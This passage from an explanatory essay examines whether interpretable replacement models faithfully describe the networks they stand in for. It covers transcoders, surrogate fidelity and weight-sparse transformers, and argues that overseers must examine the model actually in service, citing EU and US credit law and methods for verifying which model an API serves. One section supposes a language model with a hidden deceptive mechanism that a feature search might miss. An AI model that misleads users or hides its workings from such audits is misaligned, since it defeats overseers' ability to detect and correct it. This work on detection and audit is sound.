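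The two-step network comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), which set the network's weights by hand so that its true steps were known. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. The transcoder's eight active features worked as a lookup table, and four of them recognised the four patterns above. Someone who read only the transcoder would conclude that the network had memorised patterns, when it actually compares the pairs and combines the results.

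The training penalty favors this shortcut. The penalty on each active feature depends on the combined size of everything the feature writes to later layers. By Pythagoras' theorem, a feature that writes equally to two layers has a combined size √2 (about 1.41) times that of a feature that writes to one. Letting an early feature also write the final answer can therefore add less to the penalty than activating another feature later. In a longer account on the forum LessWrong, the researchers looked for signs of this in real models. Their cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders confined to single layers showed no such imbalance. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the steps GPT-2 actually takes.

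A transcoder confined to one layer has less room to depart from the original model, since it must get every intermediate result right. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that it can still do so. The original model in that paper computes the absolute value of each input separately, and a transcoder normally learns the same method. When Olah made 5 per cent of the training data a single repeated point, with 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest, the transcoder developed a feature for that point, although the original does not treat it specially. Training penalises active features, so the transcoder reduced its penalty by memorising the point with one feature instead of using three.

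Olah also tried to remove the memorising feature, which makes three outputs depend on three inputs at once. In the original model, each output depends only on its own input. He penalised the replacement for differing from the original in how its outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. The feature disappeared, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary.

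### Testing findings on the original

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an explanation taken from a replacement model is first an explanation of the replacement. They compare using replacement models to research on model organisms, in which biologists study a manageable species and draw conclusions about another because the two are similar. If the evidence for similarity is matching outputs, it cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always give the same output.

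Researchers can reply that they also test the replacement model's findings on the original. Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature that became active before the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The original model produced this answer, even though the features came from a transcoder. If it had used nothing like "Texas" as an intermediate step, the swap would probably not have had this effect.

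Šekrst and Geld partly accept the reply but conclude that the problem is "reduced and not removed", because the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder. That seems right. The experiment is good evidence that the original model computes the state before the capital. It is weaker evidence that the original represents Texas as the transcoder does, and it does not confirm the rest of the graph. The tests are also coarse, because Ameisen and colleagues usually change several related features together, check only the direction of the effects, and use the layer at which the change has the largest effect.

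Their broader measurements gave mixed results. The graphs predicted fairly well how much removing one feature would affect another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The team also made the same changes in the local replacement and the original and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. After more layers, the responses differed more, especially in size. Larger transcoders matched the original's outputs more often but were slightly less faithful on this test. Improving a replacement's output agreement may therefore make it a worse description of the original's internal steps.

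### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers also simplify transformers without training a new component, for instance by keeping only the main directions in which a layer's numbers vary. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such simplifications still describe the original model on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep, then simplified the numbers that determine the second layer's attention.

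With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from the training data. On new structures the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. An auditor who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do. In the cosmology example, by contrast, the formula generalised better than its network.

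One of the simplifications Friedman and colleagues tested made each token attend only to its single best match instead of spreading its attention. This changed little on most tests, but on sequences nested deeper than any in the training data, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75 per cent right. The rule suits the task because closing a bracket requires finding one particular earlier bracket. It also required no sample of training data. The other simplifications kept whatever varied most in such a sample, so they may have dropped weaker signals that mattered only in unfamiliar cases.

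The team found similar gaps in somewhat larger models trained on Java code. The simplified models were less faithful on other programming languages, particularly when the next word had already appeared in the program. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in unseen languages. The team found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code, so changing the inputs does not always make a simplification less faithful.

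### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a safety team searches a replacement model for a deceptive mechanism, such as features that represent an intention to mislead the user and then change the answer. If they find one, they can alter it in the original model and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If they find none, they have nothing to test. They can report that they recognised no such mechanism among the features active on the prompts they tried, but they cannot conclude that the original has none.

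The search could miss a mechanism for several reasons. One is that the mechanism may lie in the part of the model's computation that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so they could not trace the cause of the refusal. Transcoders reconstruct the model's computation poorly on unusual prompts, which are probably the ones where a safety team most needs an explanation.

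The mechanism may also depend on attention, which the graphs copy without explaining. When the same model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose "B" because of features on the token "B", but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year. The mechanism may instead depend on a feature staying inactive. Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. A graph of active features omits the suppressed ones unless the researchers already know to add them.

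Labels can also change with the wording of a prompt. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words with synonyms in a sentence about cultivating a pathogen. The most active features then concerned workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on the labels would have let the request through. Across transcoders for four models, they compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing a single word. The average overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) was between 0.57 and 0.79. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the averages fell to between 0.31 and 0.54. Some of this instability comes from the original models, since GPT-2 changed its own next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the one-word replacements.

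Ladner and Althoff also developed a method that proves an upper limit on how much a substitute can differ from the component it replaces, across all the synonyms they consider. Training that took this limit into account lowered it by about 90 per cent in a test on one layer of GPT-2. However, the method handles each layer separately and cannot yet cover a whole model.

In their study of agent memory, Mao and colleagues found no features in the smallest Qwen-3 model whose removal affected fact extraction or question answering detectably more than removing random features did. Yet an agent running on this model still recalled 54 per cent of the facts and answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly, so the search missed something in the model that supports these tasks. They use "no detectable signal" to mean only that they detected no contribution through the MLP path they traced. The search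 may also have covered too few features. In the version with 8 billion parameters, removing 100 features instead of ten raised the measured effect on fact extraction from 0.22 to 0.36.

How much reassurance a failed search gives depends on how often it would have succeeded if the mechanism were there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a deceptive mechanism, and that the search would find it half the time. If the search finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the chance falls to

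(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 5.3%.

It would fall to 9.1 per cent if the search succeeded only one time in ten. Researchers could estimate the success rate by planting deceptive mechanisms in models during training and then searching for them, although planted mechanisms may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the fidelity of such proxies as an open problem.

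### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Auditors outside an AI company usually cannot build a replacement for its model because they cannot access its internals. They may instead study an open model and hope the findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well one language model can stand in for another in *Surrogate Fidelity*. Their surrogates are ordinary language models that are not readable and were not distilled from the model they stand in for, but the measurements would also work for readable surrogates.

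They compared eleven models: four from the Llama family, four from Qwen, two from GPT and one from Gemini. The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 3,270 prompts. For each prompt x, they recorded the model's log-odds,

ℓ(x) = log P(yes) − log P(no),

which many companies' interfaces make it possible to calculate. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds. To measure attribution, they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change,

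Δℓ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without the sentence).

Attribution fidelity is the r² between two models' changes. It is high if the same sentences push both models towards the same answers by proportionate amounts. Neither measure shows how often the models agree, because two models could have an r² of 1 and still answer differently if one were consistently more inclined to say yes.

Across all pairs of models, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 (range 0.097 to 0.956) and median attribution fidelity was 0.451 (range 0.031 to 0.826). When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. They conclude that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons.

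Their own further analysis weakens this conclusion. Most of the models usually answer correctly, so their log-odds form two clusters, one for questions whose answer is yes and one for those whose answer is no. That alone produces a high correlation, even if the models' confidence varies independently within each cluster. When the team analysed the two kinds of question separately, most of the gap disappeared:

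| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models were right, they were more similar in which sentences influenced their answers than in how confident they were. The last two rows cover a restricted set of cases, which by itself tends to lower the correlation between log-odds, so they do not establish that attribution usually transfers better. There is stronger evidence that attribution fidelity was moderate throughout and that an auditor could not have predicted it from agreement on answers.

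The open models had very similar attention patterns (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention patterns explained almost none of the variation in which sentences were important for another model (median r² of 0.002).

The surrogates worked better on some prompts than on others. In the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, identified the most influential sentence for GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent on the rest. Chance would give 29 per cent, and choosing the sentence with the most words in common gave 63 per cent on that third. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help to identify the prompts on which it was a good surrogate.

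The lender could apply the same test to its tree. For each applicant, analysts would replace one input at a time with a typical value, such as average savings, and compare how the tree's and the network's risk estimates change. If the changes often differed, the tree would poorly explain the network's decisions, even for applicants on whom the two agree. The test compares only inputs and outputs, so it could not show that the models use the same internal steps.

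### Training a readable language model

The methods discussed so far try to describe a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models to be easier to interpret from the start. An ordinary transformer is dense: nearly all its weights are nonzero, and each neuron connects to many others. After every training step, the team set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

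They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit needed only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention component carries that information to where the text should close. Removing these nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance, which is evidence that the model uses them for the task.

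Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Reading the sparse model therefore helped reveal a fault in the dense models, but the researchers still had to test those models to confirm it, just as the lender's auditor has to test the network for a fault found in the tree.

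Understanding each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the circuits cover only a small part of what the models do. Researchers have since used a language model to write short descriptions of when individual weights matter, and checked the descriptions on new text. They found reliable descriptions for only 12 to 31 per cent of the weights in sparse transformers, and for a smaller share in dense ones.

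For a given total size, making a model sparser by setting more of its weights to zero simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

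Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They connected the two models with bridges before every attention stage and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back. One part of the training objective rewards accurate translation. Another penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid that starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. This is stricter than matching final outputs, because the sparse model has to be in a compatible state at every bridge. It does not guarantee that the two models take the same steps between bridges, and Gao and colleagues call their results with bridges preliminary.

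### Whether a replacement can take over

None of the replacements described here has matched a capable language model across its ordinary range of uses. The full cross-layer replacement missed half of the harder tokens that the original, a small research model, predicted correctly. The high agreement for Qwen-3 was measured on one token in a narrow set of prompts. A local replacement matches its original exactly, but only on one prompt, and it has to copy values from the original's run. The weight-sparse models are readable enough for close study on simple tasks, but they are much less capable than current commercial models.

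The lender has a readable model that does the job better than the original, but a company that relies on a capable language model has only partial descriptions of it. If the company deployed one of these instead, it would lose much of the ability it is paying for. For now, it has to oversee the original and use replacement models to help choose what to test. A small readable model might be good enough on its own for a narrow task, such as sorting messages into a few categories. Some researchers also propose turning parts of networks into code that people can check.

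If a replacement for a large model became more accurate than the original, it would be a worse explanation of the original for the same reason as the lender's tree, and at least some of its internal steps would have to differ. Error corrections could make its output match the original's exactly on any given prompt, including the original's mistakes, but those mistakes would then be partly explained by the corrections, which nobody can read.

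## The argument for overseeing the model in service

As long as the lender uses its network to decide applications, the network is the model that approves and declines people. This fact is the basis of a short argument about which model the risk committee should oversee:

1. Oversight exists to prevent and correct harmful decisions.
2. The model in service causes those decisions.
3. Findings about another model carry over to the model in service only where the two agree.
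4. Therefore, overseers must examine the model in service.

The argument does not depend on the tree's higher accuracy. Even if the tree were right about every applicant, the network would still make about 150 errors per 1,000 applications while it remained in service.

### Testing the premises

The premise about the purpose of oversight fits monitoring, explanation and correction well. It fits approval less well, because approval also involves choosing between models. A committee that examined only the network could confirm that it met every requirement without learning that a better model was available. The premise hardly applies to scientific models. The physicists who extracted a formula for dark matter from a network wanted to learn about halos, so they can study whichever model describes halos best. The argument is therefore about models that make decisions affecting people, such as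 whether to grant a loan.

An overseer can check the premise about causes by asking whose result would change if a model's output changed. If the lender's analysts alter the tree today, no applicant's result changes. The same test also identifies causes other than the network. If the lender lowers the maximum estimated default risk it accepts from 30 to 25 per cent, it declines more people even though the network is unchanged. The software that fills in missing incomes and the staff who override results also affect who is approved. Overseers should therefore examine the whole process that produces decisions, including the cut-off and the preparation of the inputs. The tree could become part of that process. If credit officers consult it when they review borderline applications, it influences results and needs oversight, even if the lender still calls it an explanation.

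The network causes the decisions only while the lender keeps it in service. If the lender switches to the tree, then by the same argument, the committee should oversee the tree. The argument therefore gives no reason to keep the network.

The premise about carrying findings over needs the most amendment. Some findings may not carry over even when the two models' outputs agree. Two models can decline the same applicant for different reasons, and a list of past applicants affected by moving a threshold in the tree shows nothing about the effects of retraining the network. Other findings are useful even without agreement, because they suggest what to test. Suppose the analysts notice that the tree approves applicants whose income is missing, because someone recorded missing incomes as €999,999. The network learned from the same records and may have the same fault. Gao and colleagues used a readable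 language model in this way. They found that long lists confused it, then confirmed the fault in ordinary models. The disagreement rates also limit how far the two models' gaps in approval rates can differ.

All these uses require running the network, either to count the disagreements or to test the suspected fault. An overseer who studies only the tree cannot tell where the two models agree. The amended argument still shows that overseers must examine the model in service, but it allows them to examine other models too.

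### Whether anyone can oversee an unreadable model

The most serious objection is that examining an unreadable network may achieve very little. The committee's members may approve test reports that they cannot question. If they read the tree instead, they would at least be judging something they understand. Defenders can reply that much of oversight requires only the network's inputs and outputs.

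The most direct check is to compare past predictions with what happened. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this outcomes analysis and suggests that a bank adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model whose results persistently fall outside the bank's limits. With 1,000 loans, the lender can estimate the network's error rate to within about two percentage points without knowing its internal structure. However, rejected applicants produce no outcomes, so the lender can't tell how many the network wrongly declined unless it approves a few of them as an experiment.

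The lender can also calculate error rates for separate groups, which may reveal a problem hidden by the average. If the network errs on 25 of 100 new customers, their error rate is well above the overall 15 per cent. This estimate is less precise than the overall rate, with a margin of eight or nine points either way, and estimates for smaller groups are less precise still. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as self-employed or new to the area, define 1,024 combinations, more than the number of loans in the test. Someone has to choose which groups to check and may overlook the one that the network treats badly. In a small tree, each leaf is a group that the model treats alike, so the auditor can start from a list of the leaves.

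In a stress test, analysts submit unusual or altered cases. They might raise every applicant's savings and look for anyone whose estimated risk goes up, or cut all incomes by a fifth to imitate a recession. These tests can reveal faults before they affect any applicant. But analysts can't test every possible case, because even 33 inputs with two values each would allow 8.6 billion combinations. Random sampling helps only with fairly common faults. If analysts test 1,000 randomly chosen applications and find no fault, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 have one. At a lender with 100,000 applications a year, that could still be 300 people.

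Incident records cover some of what the tests miss. They include complaints, decisions that staff reversed, sudden losses and software failures. A cluster of complaints from one postcode can lead analysts to a group they hadn't thought to test. But the records begin only after someone has been harmed, and most people who are wrongly declined probably never find out that the decision was a mistake.

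Reading has an advantage over all these methods because a rule covers every case to which it applies. An auditor who sees that a tree declines everyone with less than a certain amount in savings doesn't need to wait for such an applicant to learn this. So the objection is right that people can oversee a readable model in service better than an unreadable one of similar accuracy. But that doesn't justify reading the tree while the network makes the decisions, because even a perfect reading would miss the 40 errors that only the network makes. If the committee can't oversee the network well enough, it has a reason to take the network out of service, and it could use the tree instead.

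### European law on explaining decisions

European data protection law requires companies to explain the procedure that actually produced a decision. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the score and accompanying information showed very good credit standing. The explanation therefore did not account for the unfavourable assessment that led to the refusal.

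In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the right as one to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to obtain a specific result. If the apparent gap between the two results arose because the company had never sent CK the profile it made for the operator, she could obtain that profile through her right of access to her data. She was also entitled to an explanation of why the results differed, and the company had to explain how it had obtained the result of the actual profiling. The judges left it to the Austrian court to decide whether the gap existed.

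The case did not involve a surrogate, but its reasoning applies to one. If the lender's network declines an applicant whom the tree would have approved, a letter based on the tree would describe a good applicant without explaining why she was refused. This is very close to CK's situation. If both models decline her, the letter has the right result but may still describe a procedure that the lender didn't apply.

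The ruling does not require the lender to use a readable model. The judges rejected both a bare mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step as explanations, because neither is concise and intelligible. They also held that a complex procedure does not excuse a company from explaining it. They suggested that the Austrian court could accept information about how far changing the person's data would have led to a different result.

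A lender can obtain that information by running the network repeatedly. Suppose the network estimates an applicant's risk at 34 per cent and the cut-off is 30 per cent. The analysts raise her savings in small steps and change nothing else, and the estimate falls below the cut-off when her savings reach €2,400. But the tree would approve her with €1,000. If the lender used the tree to write its letter, she might save €1,000, apply again and be refused again. The tree can help the analysts decide which inputs to vary, but they have to run the network to find the right amount.

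Companies sometimes refuse to explain a score by claiming that the method is a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret and override its output, and stop it. These requirements apply to the system in use, so a readable copy kept for the risk committee would not satisfy them. However, they do not clearly require anyone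 to be able to read the model's internal structure. A provider might meet them with good tests, clear documentation and a working means of stopping the system.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the CJEU's reading of the GDPR will still matter for fully automated refusals.

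The Act also affects a lender that wants to change models, because a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change made after the system goes into service that the provider did not plan in its original assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the network with the tree could easily qualify, because the lender would have established the network's accuracy and robustness but not the tree's. A provider that expects to make the change could describe and assess both models at the start. The lender probably could not avoid the Act by arguing that a tree is only a set of rules. The Act's preamble excludes systems whose rules people alone have defined, but an algorithm derived the tree's rules from data.

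Most of these duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

### American rules on stated reasons

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that declines a consumer to give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and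 it may not leave out one that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

Suppose the network declines an applicant mainly because of late payments, and the tree would have declined him because of low savings. The lender can't give low savings as the reason unless they were also a principal reason for the network's decision. But the CFPB requires less detail than the CJEU. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or explaining how the factor affected the result.

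The CFPB describes two ways to select the reasons, and both assume that each factor has its own score. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. An applicant might receive 12 points for savings, where those applicants averaged 30, and 20 for payment history, where they averaged 24. Savings are the main reason, because the applicant fell 18 points short on savings and only four on payment history. A neural network doesn't assign separate points to its inputs, so the lender has to estimate each input's contribution, and the usual methods for this can be misleading. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar, but this is hard to show for a model that has no points to compare.

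Another part of the interpretation ties the reasons a lender gives to the stage that caused the refusal. Some lenders score an application first and then have a person review it. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but fails the review, the reasons must come from the review, even if the scoring system considered the same factors. If the score falls in a grey area and the lender declines after a review, the reasons must come from both stages.

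The rule was still in force in late 2026, although the CFPB had withdrawn some of the guidance on how to apply it. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, which the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, counts 69 withdrawn documents and points out that the withdrawals changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation (NCLC, 2025).

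The CFPB has changed other parts of Regulation B. The law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that a rule effective 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", the regulation's basis for disparate impact claims. Dai and colleagues' point that the written law had not changed therefore no longer holds for this regulation. The change leaves the rule on stated reasons intact but makes differences in approval rates less important legally, so an American lender may now have to justify subgroup tests to its management on other grounds. The change may not last, as two organisations challenged it in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent the two organisations.

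### Bank guidance and the rule list

American bank supervisors also publish guidance on managing the risks of models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance they had used since 2011, with SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary statistical models and neural networks such as the lender's, but not generative AI.

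The agencies ask banks to concentrate on material models. Materiality depends on how much of the business relies on a model's output and what the bank uses the model for. Much more of the business relies on the network that decides every application than on a tree that appears only in committee papers, though the reverse would be true if the lender swapped them. The agencies also accept that checking a model's theoretical basis may be less practical than using interpretability measures or benchmarking it against other models. A bank could therefore use a surrogate as evidence when it validates the network, but the network would still be the model under validation.

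The agencies' guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, and also deterministic rule-based processes with "no statistical, economic, or financial theories underpinning their design or use". A lender that deploys a short distilled rule list probably can't rely on this exclusion to avoid the guidance. The list is deterministic and rule-based, but analysts used statistical methods to fit it to the network's outputs, and the lender uses it to predict defaults. The exclusion better fits a rule that a manager wrote to comply with a law, such as declining all applicants under 18.

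A bank could still argue that the rule list falls outside the definition, which covers only complex methods that produce quantitative estimates. Five rules that sort applicants into "good" and "bad" are not very complex, and the bank could claim that a category is not an estimate. If supervisors accepted this, the bank could remove the list from its model inventory and stop validating it, even though the list decided the same loans as the network had and might repeat some of its mistakes. That would be a poor result. The agencies treat complexity as a source of risk, so they would allow lighter checks on a simple model, but just as many loans would depend on it.

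The practical consequences would be limited, since SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize banks just for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. For tools outside its scope, the agencies expect banks to choose appropriate controls using their own risk management practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, repeats the same definition in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announces that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

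### Establishing which model is in service

An audit of the model in service is useful only if the auditor actually has that model. The lender may have retrained its network since giving the auditor a copy, or one of its servers may still be running last year's version. Many banks also buy models from suppliers who don't share the code or data.

The check is simple for a network that always gives the same output for the same input. The auditor runs the audited copy on a sample of recent applications from the lender's records and compares its results with the recorded ones. If the lender were using the tree instead, the two would disagree on about 6 per cent of applications, and the chance of seeing no disagreement in 100 would be 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. If the tree handled only a tenth of the applications, the auditor would need about 500 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a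 disagreement. Comparing the estimated risks would reveal a difference sooner, because two models seldom give exactly the same probability.

Language models are harder to check because companies often use them through another firm's servers, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of testing whether a service runs the model it advertises. In earlier research, programs trained to recognise a model's writing style had told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. But they did no better than guessing, at 49 to 52 per cent, when distinguishing a model from a compressed version that stored its numbers less precisely. Checking for exact matches was too strict. Even when the team set each service to always choose the most probable token, none of the answers to 100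 questions exactly matched those from the team's own copy of the model.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens give a stronger signal, because small changes in the weights alter them. They also vary slightly between computers, so the auditor has to allow for some difference. To use them, the auditor needs a reference copy of the model and a service that discloses the probabilities, which many services do not.

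A simple comparison with a reference copy can also wrongly flag an honest service that runs the right model with different settings, for example by adding its own instructions or turning off extended reasoning. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, studied this problem in services that use language models to write software. When they used their own measurements to compare an honest service running Qwen3.5-27B only with the model at its default settings, 68.6 per cent of audits ended in a false accusation. Collecting more evidence made the problem worse, because it made the harmless difference in settings easier to detect. Some legitimate settings changed the model's behaviour more than altering its weights did.

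Their solution is to list the authorised configurations in advance and test the service against each of them. For every configuration g, the auditor calculates a p-value, p_g, on the assumption that an honest service is using it. The auditor rejects the service's claim only if

max p_g ≤ 0.05,

which means that no authorised configuration offers a plausible explanation of the evidence. With this method, false accusations of the Qwen service fell to 1.4 per cent. Across 18 combinations of models, tasks and software, the average AUC for separating honest services from substitutes was 0.992, while none of six earlier methods exceeded 0.77. The result was weaker, at 0.877, for models made by blending the advertised model's weights with those of a close relative. Lu and colleagues counted a method as valid unless its false-accusation rate was clearly above 5 per cent, so the 18 valid results do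 not mean that every measured rate was below that level. The guarantee also depends on the list. An honest service with a configuration that nobody thought to include could still fail.

Another method uses only the returned text and a copy of the advertised model. It comes from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, and it aims to detect services that send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each answer by how surprising its tokens are to the advertised model:

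z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise under the model's predictions at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. An answer typical of the model has a z close to zero. Unusual settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the auditor first chooses the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero. The auditor then counts the answers with a z above 3 and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

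The team tested the method on 26 services that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. They then simulated services in which a tenth of 200 requests went to another model. The results for Qwen3.8-27B, with requests like those of an ordinary user, show how much detection depends on the substitute:

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Audits that detected it |
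|---|---|
| Model from another developer | 100% |
| Related model with a different design | 100% |
| Smaller related model | 99% |
| Previous version, from an independent provider | 69% |
| Previous version, from the developer's own platform | 0% |

In 13 of the 16 combinations tested, the detection rate was at least 69 per cent. The last row matters for oversight because an outdated version is a likely source of error even at an honest company. The detection rate in that row stayed at zero with 400 requests, so passing the test does not prove that a service runs the current version.

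Hardware can provide more direct evidence. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce a signed record of the software and weights loaded into it. The auditor compares this record with one made from the audited model. Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a small language model on one graphics processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the model produced 943 tokens per second with protection and 971 without it, a loss of about 3 per cent. With a single request, the loss was about 15 per cent, and the first token took 71 milliseconds instead of 65.

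This method requires the service to install suitable hardware and publish enough information for the comparison, and the auditor has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the service. For a lender, the record would also need to cover the cut-off and the software that prepares the inputs. Otherwise the auditor could confirm that the audited network was running but miss that a different cut-off determined who received a loan.

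## The argument for replacing the original with its surrogate

Overseers have to examine the model in service, but the lender can choose which model that is. On past applications, its tree made fewer errors than its network, and people can read the tree. This suggests a short argument for switching:

1. The tree is at least as accurate as the network.
2. The tree is easier to oversee.
3. The network has no other advantage that would justify keeping it.
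4. Therefore, the lender should put the tree into service and retire the network.

This is a dominance argument. In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If the lender accepts the argument, the tree replaces the original model in service.

The argument doesn't require the tree to agree with the network, because a replacement only has to predict defaults. Disagreement does make the tree a worse explanation of the network.

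A dominance argument is attractive because nobody has to decide how much accuracy a readable model is worth, but a single advantage of the network is enough to defeat it. Some of these advantages are minor. Switching would require a new assessment by the lender, and the tree would probably still need validation under SR 26-2. A readable model may also be easier to game. Rudin answers that a well-designed score rewards only changes that really make someone a better risk, but an applicant could meet the tree's savings threshold for a day without becoming one. The more serious doubts are about accuracy and readability.

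### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's position is broader than the dominance argument, because it applies even if nobody has distilled a surrogate. She wants organisations that make high-stakes decisions to build readable models from the start instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards.

She rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Reading the models then helped her team find faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were simple. If this is typical, a test on past loans understates the value of the lender's tree,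 because analysts can keep improving a model they understand.

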